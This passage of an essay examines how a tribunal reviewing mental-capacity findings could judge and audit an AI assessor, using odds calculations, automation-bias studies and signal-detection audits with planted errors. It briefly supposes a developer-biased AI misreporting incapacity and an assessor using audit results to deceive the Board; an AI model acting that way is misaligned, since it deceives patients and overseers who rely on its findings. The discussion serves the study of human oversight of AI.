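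**Prior odds.** Even odds would be about right on a psychiatric ward like the one at the Maudsley, where researchers found about 45 per cent of new patients incapable. They would be far too high for a programme that offered brain implants to thousands of people who seem well and assessed everyone who refused. If 5 per cent of those people lack capacity, the prior odds are 1 to 19, and the same disagreement leaves a 57 per cent chance of incapacity. The Board would have to estimate the percentage itself. The legal presumption of capacity doesn't supply it, because it only settles who has to prove the case.

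**Honesty.** Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the AI would report incapacity whatever the truth, perhaps because its developer also sells the implant. It would then report incapacity for 99.05 per cent of people who lack capacity and 5.95 per cent of people who have it. The likelihood ratio of its finding falls from 99 to 16.6, and the final odds fall to about 4 to 1. More intelligence would barely help, because even an AI that never made an honest mistake would falsely report incapacity for one capable person in 20, giving a likelihood ratio of only 20. Past a certain point, evidence of the AI's honesty is therefore more useful to the Board than further evidence of its intelligence.

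Nobody could show that the AI is 99 per cent accurate, because there are no agreed answers to score capacity findings against. If the Board thinks the AI is equally likely to be 99 per cent accurate or no better than the reviewer, the odds drop to about 2 to 1. This may be the most realistic objection to the original figure, since it doesn't depend on suspecting the AI of anything.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios assumes that the AI's and the reviewer's errors are independent, given whether the person has capacity. But an interview that misleads one may well mislead the other. If the reviewer notices only half of the AI's mistakes but is still right 80 per cent of the time overall, the odds that the AI is right when they disagree rise from 25 to 1 to 39 to 1. Even if she noticed all of its mistakes, the odds would only fall to 20 to 1, because she would still disagree with about a fifth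 of its correct findings.

Some evidence suggests that people and AIs make the same mistakes. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used ten existing datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos, to test a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. The second person sided with the AI in 71 per cent of the disputes where it was right, but against it in only 47 per cent of those where it was wrong. This suggests that cases an AI gets wrong tend to be hard for people too.

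In all ten datasets, the procedure still did better than showing people the AI's advice. People who disagreed with the AI and then saw its answer kept their own view in 80 per cent of cases when the AI was wrong and 66 per cent when it was right. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, so someone sticking to her opinion after seeing the AI's answer is almost no evidence that the AI is wrong.

A panel can do better than one reviewer. If three members are each 80 per cent accurate, make independent mistakes and all think that Ms A has capacity, the odds of incapacity fall to 99/64, or about 1.5 to 1. If five such members all agree, the odds are 99/1,024, or roughly 10 to 1 in favour of capacity. This is a good argument for larger panels, but the calculation overstates their advantage because board members hear the same witnesses and talk to one another. Five of them may amount to two or three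 independent opinions.

The calculation so far treats the two errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that wrongly taking away a person's right to decide is 30 times worse than wrongly leaving it in place. The reviewer who corrected eight mistakes and made 198 would have prevented 240 units of harm and caused 198, so she would be right to overrule. Confirming the finding does less harm only if the odds that the person lacks capacity exceed the ratio of the two harms. Here the odds are about 25 to 1 and the ratio is 30 to 1.

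Whether 30 is a reasonable figure is a value judgement, so the AI has no special authority over it. The figure should probably depend on the decision, and be higher for imposed brain surgery, which is hard to undo, than for a course of antibiotics, which is soon over. But the Board isn't free to choose any ratio it likes. The Supreme Court of Canada recognised in *Starson* that unwarranted findings "severely infringe upon a person's right to self-determination", yet it kept the ordinary civil standard of proof, which requires only a probability above 50 per cent. A legislature that thought wrongful findings were 30 times worse would have to require about 97 per cent.

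### Grounds that can outweigh a good record

The calculation is about a reviewer's general impression. Other grounds for disagreeing can be much stronger.

If the AI applied the wrong legal test, for instance by treating disbelief as incapacity, the Board can overrule its finding regardless of the AI's record. The judges in *Starson* overruled a finding on this ground without working out any odds, and the Board can do the same. The newer analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues offers some support for having the AI make predictions and the Board apply the law. Combinations in which people and AIs handled different parts of a task tended to do better, although the analysis can't show that dividing the work was the reason.

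A mistake in the evidence is also a stronger reason to overrule the finding than a reviewer's impression. The AI's 99 per cent accuracy is an average over all its findings, most of which presumably contain no obvious mistake. Suppose the Board plays the recording and hears that the AI misunderstood the answer on which the finding depends. The relevant figure is then the AI's accuracy in cases like that, which could be far lower. If it is right in only 60 per cent of them, its likelihood ratio drops to 1.5. The reviewer's opinion, which barely changed the probability of incapacity when the ratio was 99, now brings it down to 27 per cent.

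New evidence can have the same effect. Suppose that 60 per cent of capable people would give good answers to all the questions in Ms A's fresh interview, but only 0.3 per cent of people who lack capacity would. If she answers them all well, the likelihood ratio is 200 in favour of capacity. Combined with the AI's odds of 99 to 1 that she lacks capacity, this leaves about a 33 per cent chance that she lacks it.

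The Board should give Ms A's new answers to the AI before relying on this calculation. If the AI changes its finding, the dispute is over. If it doesn't, its finding already takes her answers into account, and the Board would count them twice by using them in the calculation. The Board should ask why they made no difference. The AI might reply that someone had coached Ms A, which the Board could investigate. If the AI could say only that something it couldn't explain outweighed her answers, the Board would again have to rely on the AI's record.

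### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Philosophers disagree about whether a person who accepts that someone else is a better judge should still weigh her own reasons. Linda Zagzebski thinks she shouldn't. Baril's *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's book of the same name, explains her view that an authority's belief replaces a person's other reasons rather than being added to them. This is justified if the person conscientiously judges that she will do better by believing the authority than by working it out herself. On this view, Board members who judged the AI to be better than themselves at assessing capacity would set aside their impressions of Ms A.

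The main argument for replacing one's own judgment with an authority's comes from Joseph Raz, and *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018) quotes it at length. If I make up my own mind first and then give the authority's opinion some extra weight, I will make mistakes at my own higher rate whenever I still disagree with it. I can only match its accuracy by following it every time. Zagzebski adds an experiment in which a light flashes green 75 per cent of the time and a different light flashes red the rest of the time. Rats always bet on green and are right 75 per cent of the time. People bet on green about 75 per cent of the time, and if they do so at random, they are right only 62.5 per cent of the time.

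Lackey thinks we should treat an expert as an adviser whose opinion is evidence to weigh along with everything else. She points out that jurors would be largely superfluous if they had to accept whatever an expert witness told them. She also argues that following an authority except when its opinion is highly doubtful would be more accurate than following it every time, and that we need our own background knowledge to notice when an opinion is doubtful. Zagzebski accepts that a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour may lose her authority over the patient. Lackey thinks anyone who reaches that conclusion is already weighing evidence.

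Lackey doesn't recommend that people always add their own reasons to the expert's, and her earlier article, *To preempt or not to preempt*, rejects both that view and the view that they should always replace their own reasons with the expert's. The dispute continues, with Hexsel defending a narrower version of replacement in which a layperson may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases.

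The two views lead to the same result when the reviewer has only an impression. Zagzebski would have her ignore it, and a reviewer who weighed it properly would find it outweighed by the AI's 99. The views differ when the hearing turns up something specific, and there Lackey has the better argument. Raz expressly assumes that no other relevant information is available, but a hearing exists to produce such information. A board that had replaced its own reasons with the AI's would have no use for the recording, the advocate or Ms A's own answers.

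Lackey also describes a cancer specialist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, but knows this only because a competent colleague told her the diagnosis without details. Lackey argues that even if the specialist knows the diagnosis is right, she isn't in a position to assert it as an expert because she can't answer the patient's questions. A doctor who presented the AI's finding at Ms A's hearing might be in the same position. If so, the Board should question the AI directly or have a doctor who has checked the evidence attend.

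When the AI assessor and the advocate disagree, the Board faces a version of the layperson's problem of choosing between rival experts, which Goldman (2001) made famous in *Experts*. Goldman suggests considering how well each expert answers the other, whether further experts agree, what qualified people think of them, their interests and biases, and their past records. He warns that agreement counts for little when some experts merely repeat others, so five copies of the assessor would be hardly more persuasive than one. The assessor's record is also hard to establish, so the Board would have to rely mostly on the exchange between the AIs and on who stands to gain from the implant.

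*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes the alternative of settling the question oneself as extremely unpromising because experts have an advantage by definition. Experts do have an advantage in assessing the prediction about Ms A's brain, but a much smaller one in judging whether she answered a question that everyone in the room heard.

### Who bears the mistakes

In some cases, the Board will neither find a mistake nor be satisfied that the finding is right. The Board then decides by a default rule. It could confirm every finding unless someone shows an error, overrule every finding unless the evidence proves it, or postpone the decision and use only reversible measures in the meantime.

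To see how the rules differ, consider an invented example in which people challenge 1,000 findings, of which 960 are right and 40 are wrong. Of the right findings, the Board correctly finds 900 proven by the evidence, mistakenly sees an error in 10, and remains in doubt about 50. Of the wrong findings, the Board mistakenly finds 10 proven, identifies the error in 16, and remains in doubt about 14.

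| Default rule | Capable people who lose the right to decide | People without capacity who keep it | Decisions postponed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm unless error is shown | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Overrule unless proved | 10 | 60 | 0 |
| Postpone the doubtful cases | 10 | 10 | 64 |

Confirming by default makes 34 mistakes in total, compared with 70 for overruling by default. But overruling by default does less harm if wrongly removing someone's right to decide is more than about 3.6 times as bad as wrongly leaving it in place. Postponing looks best of all if waiting does little damage to the 64 people concerned, 50 of whom lack capacity.

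Ms A's case could easily be one of the doubtful ones. Suppose she explains fairly well in a new interview what dementia would mean for her, and nobody finds a mistake in the AI's evidence. The AI still reports that she can't appreciate the risk, basing this on a pattern in her pauses that the Board can't assess.

#### Confirm unless error is shown

Ms A loses, and her substitute may consent to the implant. If the AI is wrong, she alone is harmed, by brain surgery that she was entitled to refuse. The rule also works worse as the capability gap grows, since a more capable assessor's mistakes are harder for her to find. The Board couldn't tell her whether she lost because the AI was right or because it was wrong in a way that no human could detect.

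The best argument for this rule is that people who lack capacity deserve protection too, and an accurate AI would protect more of them. This would be a strong argument if someone could demonstrate the accuracy, but the rule would still reverse the burden of proof in both England and Ontario.

#### Overrule unless the finding is proved

Ms A keeps her right to refuse. If the AI is right about everything, the harm again falls on her, this time as a dementia she could have avoided, after a choice she wasn't able to make. Some of it might fall on her sister too, as her carer. This rule would be riskiest for people who can talk convincingly about their situation but can't appreciate it.

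As proof, the Board should require evidence about Ms A herself that it can check, and use the AI's record only to help decide how much weight that evidence deserves. Otherwise, the AI's lawyer could argue that a record of 99 per cent accuracy meets the civil standard by itself, since it leaves odds of 25 to 1 even after the Board disagrees. If the Board accepted that argument, it would confirm nearly every finding, and this rule would turn into the previous one. The requirement is harder to defend if an AI's accuracy on capacity ever becomes measurable, because the Board would then knowingly accept more mistakes in order to have reasons it can examine.

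#### Delay and use reversible measures

The Board could postpone the implant for six months while a different assessor sees Ms A, someone explains the choice to her again and her doctors repeat the scans. If the forecast is dementia within ten years, the delay may do her little harm. The AI could estimate how much less effective the implant would be after six months, and doctors could test that estimate on other patients. But until somebody proves that she lacks capacity, Ms A can also refuse the scans, so even the reversible measures need her agreement.

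Delay favours Ms A, who doesn't want the implant and goes without it while the Board waits. If the implant only works before symptoms start, a long enough delay decides the case in her favour without a ruling. Delay can also harm the patient in ways nobody intended, as it did when Starson spent nearly seven years in detention without treatment. Any delay should have a fixed end date and a list of the results that would lead the Board to confirm or overrule the finding.

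Ontario's Board currently can't do this on its own initiative, because it has to decide within a day of the hearing's end. A legislature would have to create the power and choose one of the other two rules for cases still in doubt when the time runs out. For Ms A, it should choose the rule that requires proof, since she would otherwise be living with a device in her brain based on a finding that nobody had been able to check. Six months is far too long for the patient with gangrene who insists that her blackened foot is healthy, but the Board would hardly need that time, because it could look at the foot and ask her about it.

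## How to tell whether review has become deference

Whatever default rule applies, the Board could hold every hearing on time, listen to Ms A's advocate, write its reasons and still approve whatever the AI finds. Deferring to a better assessor can be rational, but a legislature that gives people a right to a hearing should know whether hearings can change the outcome. Some people already suspect that hearings can't change the outcome when boards review human doctors.

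### Ontario's 90 per cent

The Investigative Journalism Bureau's *Ontarians contesting involuntary care face low likelihood of success, IJB analysis shows* (2026) covers ten years of outcomes and more than 100,000 applications at the Consent and Capacity Board. The Board sided with doctors in 90 per cent of its decisions on forced treatment and 82 per cent of those on forced hospitalisation.

Some lawyers who represent patients attribute this to deference. Melissa Lukings thinks the Board defers because people want to believe that doctors don't keep anyone in hospital arbitrarily. D'Arcy Hiltz, who has also chaired the Board, says the doctor is sometimes assumed to be right. He remembers a judge on one appeal asking why they were there at all, since the physician had already said Hiltz's client wasn't capable.

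The Board's vice-chair, Lora Patton, thinks the figures show that the system works. Preparing evidence for a hearing is a lot of work, so in her view doctors turn up only when their case is strong and otherwise reverse the order themselves. Something like this happened in the case Carolino describes. The psychiatrist cancelled the patient's involuntary admission on the day of the hearing because the patient no longer met the criteria, and the Board confirmed only the finding of incapacity. The patient got his way on the admission without the Board ruling against the doctor.

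The 90 per cent figure fits both explanations. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 findings the Board rules on are wrong. A careful board might overrule 90 of them, along with ten correct ones. A board that chose 100 findings at random to overrule would reject about ten wrong ones and 90 correct ones. Both boards would side with doctors 90 per cent of the time. Knowing how many findings doctors withdraw after a patient applies would help test Patton's explanation, but it wouldn't show how well the Board judges the ones that remain.

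The reasons patients win are more informative. The Bureau also read more than 50 of the Board's written decisions, and it reports that slightly more than half of the patients' few wins were on procedural grounds, such as an unsigned form or a late notice. A board member can be sure that a signature is missing without knowing any psychiatry, whatever a psychiatrist says. A board reluctant to dispute medical judgement would produce this pattern, but so would one that examines medical judgement closely and seldom finds anything wrong with it.

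An AI assessor would presumably avoid procedural mistakes such as a missing signature. If such mistakes account for about half of the successful challenges to forced treatment, eliminating them would lower the share of findings the Board overrules from 10 per cent to about 5, even if the Board became no more deferential. The present rate is therefore a poor baseline for judging whether the Board defers to an AI.

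### What officials do with a computer's recommendation

In 2014, Polish job centres began using a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could reject the system's choice, but AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports early statistics showing that they did so in just under one case in 100.

People can evidently defer to a system they think little of. In a government evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres said the clerks' system was useless in their daily work. But the clerks mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they feared trouble from their supervisors if anyone later questioned a decision.

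Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be abused again. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, a 2014 study found that officers kept the automatic score in 95 per cent of cases. The rules partly explain this. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues note that in the version used until 2024, officers could raise the risk level but not lower it, so an officer who thought a score was too high had no way to record that.

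The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) describes the case of Lobna Hemid, whom VioGén rated as low risk in 2022. The police accepted the rating and sent her home without further protection, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. One death doesn't show that officers would do better without the system, which The Star credits with reducing repeat attacks overall.

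An override can also be a mistake. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which the algorithm rated a woman's risk as low, and officers lowered this to no apparent risk without further inquiries. In 2020, a Spanish court held the Interior Ministry liable for failing to protect her properly. An auditor who treated every override as a sign of independent judgement would have given those officers credit.

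The American insurer Cigna is an extreme case. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica obtained company records showing that Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, after software flagged a mismatch between the diagnosis and the procedure. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, and one of them rejected 121,000. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50 rejections at a time.

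Cigna Healthcare (2023) replied that the process uses simple code-matching software, not AI, and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures that patients have already received. It also said these denials make up less than 1 per cent of its claims. Nobody can open and read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, although the company told ProPublica it was incorrect to say that its doctors reject claims without examining them.

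Cigna also expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal, so a small number of successful appeals would have been little evidence of how many denials were wrong. The same is true of capacity findings if people like Ms A have to find out for themselves that they can apply to the Board.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output and discount information that contradicts it. Researchers usually measure it by deliberately giving people wrong advice.

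*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately incorrect AI suggestion. The wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings among inexperienced radiologists from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their share still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

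Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors chose the right diagnosis 76.1 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the others. If the errors lowered accuracy only in those three cases, the drop there was about twice as large.

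Other experiments give figures that look much smaller. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. They abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found rates below 10 per cent both at the US military academy at West Point and among the general public. But the 7 per cent is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right or the expert already agreed with it. The radiologists' figures cover only cases where the AI was wrong, which are the cases that matter to someone wrongly found to lack capacity.

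The pathology experiment is also useful because the experts recorded their own judgements before they saw the AI's advice, so the researchers could count how many changed for better or worse. The advice led the experts to correct 29 wrong judgements and to change 38 correct ones to wrong ones.

A warning can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors used recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. Some may have thought harder when the light was red, while others may only have deferred to the light instead. If the assessor were superintelligent, the models behind the light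 would need to be good enough to notice the assessor's mistakes, and so would Ms A's advocate.

### Measuring what the reviewer adds

A reviewer's overrule rate depends both on how well she tells wrong findings from right ones and on how much evidence of a mistake she needs before she overrules. Signal detection theory separates the first, called sensitivity (d′), from the second, called the criterion. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI. Overruling a wrong finding is a hit, and overruling a right one is a false alarm.

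Sensitivity is calculated as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A reviewer with a hit rate of 60 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent has a d′ of 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9. If the two rates are equal, d′ is zero, however often she overrules. A review can be meaningful only if d′ is above zero.

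Suppose an AI makes 1,000 findings of incapacity, of which ten are wrong. The table compares four reviewers.

| Reviewer | Wrong findings overruled (of 10) | Right findings overruled (of 990) | d′ | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms everything | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 99.0% |
| Overrules 10% at random | 1 | 99 | 0 | 89.2% |
| 60% hits, 5% false alarms | 6 | 50 | 1.9 | 94.6% |
| Equally sensitive, more suspicious | 9 | 266 | 1.9 | 73.3% |

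Judging independence by how often a reviewer overrules findings would favour the random reviewer, who overrules 100, over the one with 60 per cent hits, who overrules only 56. Accuracy is just as misleading, because the reviewer who confirms everything has the best score but never corrects a wrong finding. The reviewer with 60 per cent hits does correct some, but she reverses about eight right findings for each wrong one, so her overruling does good on balance only if wrongly confirming a finding is more than about eight times as bad as wrongly overruling one.

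The suspicious reviewer needs less evidence to overrule than the one above her in the table, but she is no better at spotting mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a shift of this kind in AI systems that check other AIs. Five language models reviewed restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's requirements. Some recommendations came with no account of how another AI had supposedly checked them. Others came with accounts of varying detail, up to one that claimed the AI had verified the requirement in question.

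The reviewing models caught at least 99 per cent of the errors whichever account they read, although the researchers had expected that a detailed one might make them gullible. Some models became more suspicious instead. When the evidence didn't show which restaurant each customer review was about, false alarms rose from 39 per cent with no account to 60 per cent with the most detailed one. Accuracy fell from 80 to 70 per cent, but d′, which measures how well the models could tell errors from non-errors, did not fall. Labelling the evidence made false alarms much rarer. Three of the five models accounted for most of the shift, and nobody has repeated the test with people, so a long explanation from Ms A's assessor may not have the same effect on the Board. Still, if a board started overruling more findings after the AI began giving longer explanations, it would not necessarily be reviewing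 them any better.

### Planting errors

In ordinary cases, nobody can count hits and false alarms, because there is no agreed answer about who has capacity. An auditor can solve this problem by planting errors. She changes something a finding depends on, for example by attributing another patient's answer to Ms A, or by treating disbelief as inability. She then gives the altered version to some reviewers and the original to others. She knows the altered finding rests on something false, even if she doesn't know whether Ms A has capacity.

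The auditor should count a hit only when the reviewer names the planted error. Chen and colleagues call this a right-reason hit, and 98 per cent of their models' hits qualified. Without this rule, a reviewer who objected to everything would seem to have found every mistake. The auditor should also read the reviewer's reasons for any apparent false alarm, because the original finding may contain a real error she hadn't noticed.

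If a board catches none of 30 planted errors, its true detection rate is probably below 10 per cent, because a board that caught one error in ten would miss all 30 only 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰). If it catches 18, the best estimate is 60 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 41 and 77 per cent.

The auditor should use equal numbers of altered and unaltered findings, because unequal numbers can inflate d′. d′ can't be calculated when a rate is exactly zero, so researchers often add half a case to each count and one to each total, as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does. With ten wrong findings and 990 right ones, this correction would give a reviewer who confirmed everything a d′ of about 1.6, almost as high as that of the reviewer who catches six errors in ten. With 30 of each, it would correctly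 give her zero.

No real person should lose a hearing because of a planted error, so the test is safest in a mock hearing, or on a paper file that members read before a real hearing. But members who know they are being tested will probably look harder than they would after 100 sound findings in a row. Mixing the altered files into ordinary work would be more realistic but slow. If one file in 50 contained a planted error, the Board would have to read 1,500 files to encounter 30 planted errors.

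Neither the Board nor the AI's developer should run the audit. Eticas' *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022) observed that most studies of the Spanish system came from researchers who had helped develop it. The assessor shouldn't see the results either, because it could use a list of the errors the Board misses to deceive the Board.

### Errors nobody would think to plant

The main weakness of the method is that people can plant only errors they can conceive of, and a superintelligence may make other kinds. Even the errors in Chen and colleagues' experiment were easy ones, because the evidence against each was always on the screen. The researchers say their results do not show what would happen with concealed errors. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, call the ability to detect failures the fundamental requirement of oversight, and warn that reviewers may not understand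 enough to find a particular kind of failure.

Suppose a board catches 60 per cent of planted errors and has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. If only one in ten of the AI's real errors is of a kind that people would think to plant, and the Board overrules the other nine no more often than it overrules right findings, its true hit rate is

0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 5% = 10.5%

Its d′ is then about 0.4, not the 1.9 the audit reported. Nobody would know this, because nobody knows what share of the AI's errors resemble the planted ones.

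The auditor could widen the range by having AIs plant errors too, starting with a weak model and moving up to one as capable as the assessor. Suppose the Board catches 60 per cent of the errors that people plant, 40 per cent of those from a mid-sized model and 15 per cent of those from the best model available. That trend would be a better guide to the Board's performance against a superintelligence than the 60 per cent alone, though it would still require extrapolation.

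An AI could plant errors that no person would have devised but that people can recognise once it points them out. An example might be a misreading of a remark 31 minutes into the interview. If people can't see that something is an error even after an explanation, they have only the AI's word that it is one and can't use it to score anyone. A very low score therefore shows that the Board isn't catching even recognisable errors. A high score shows that the Board isn't simply deferring, but not that it can catch the errors a superintelligence would actually make.

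### Other signs of deference

Planted errors take time to arrange, so an auditor would also want signs that she can look for in ordinary cases.

One possible sign of deference is that the Board's reasons repeat the assessor's. This shows where the Board got its reasons, but not that it accepted them without thinking, since it might also repeat an argument it had examined and found sound. The assessor's side also often supplies most of the evidence. According to the judgment published by Canadian Lawyer, the Board in Darrell Bruder's case relied on the psychiatrist's testimony and notes, supported by entries from nurses and a social worker, so any decision against him was bound to resemble her account.

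Omissions from the Board's reasons may be more revealing. Lawyers told the Investigative Journalism Bureau that unbearable side effects significantly affected whether their clients would accept treatment, but the Board's published decisions rarely discuss patients' experiences with medication. If the Board confirmed the finding against Ms A without mentioning her best answer, she would have good reason to doubt that the Board had considered it. If the Board's reasons repeated a mistake from the AI's finding, that would be even stronger evidence of deference, because the Board could have corrected the mistake by playing the recording. In Ontario, though, an auditor would often have no written reasons to compare with the AI's finding.

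Another sign is that reviewers record an opinion only after they have seen the finding. This doesn't prove deference, but it means deference can't be ruled out, as with the Ordu specialists, who revised fewer opinions when they had the AI's answer in front of them. Each Board member could watch Ms A's interview and write down a view before reading the AI's reasons. Members would still know that the AI had found Ms A incapable, because otherwise there would be no hearing. An auditor could hide this in a practice session by mixing in interviews with people the AI had found capable. The auditor could also plant errors in some of the findings. If members changed their minds to match the AI as readily when its finding contained an error as when it didn't, they would be following it regardless of its merits.

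It also helps to record how long each review takes. If the Board spends as long on a delirious patient who doesn't know where she is as on Ms A, habit or the timetable probably determines how closely it looks at each case. But a longer review isn't necessarily a better one, because a member can spend an hour finding reasons to agree. In the pathology experiment, time pressure didn't change how often experts gave up a correct judgement for a wrong one, although it seemed to make those errors larger.

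Finally, an auditor should ask how hard it is for a member to disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. The Polish clerks also had to worry about their supervisors. If a Board member can confirm a finding by ticking a box but has to write five pages to overrule it, she may save time by confirming findings she doubts. Requiring equally full reasons for both decisions would remove that incentive and give the auditor reasons to examine when the Board confirms a finding.
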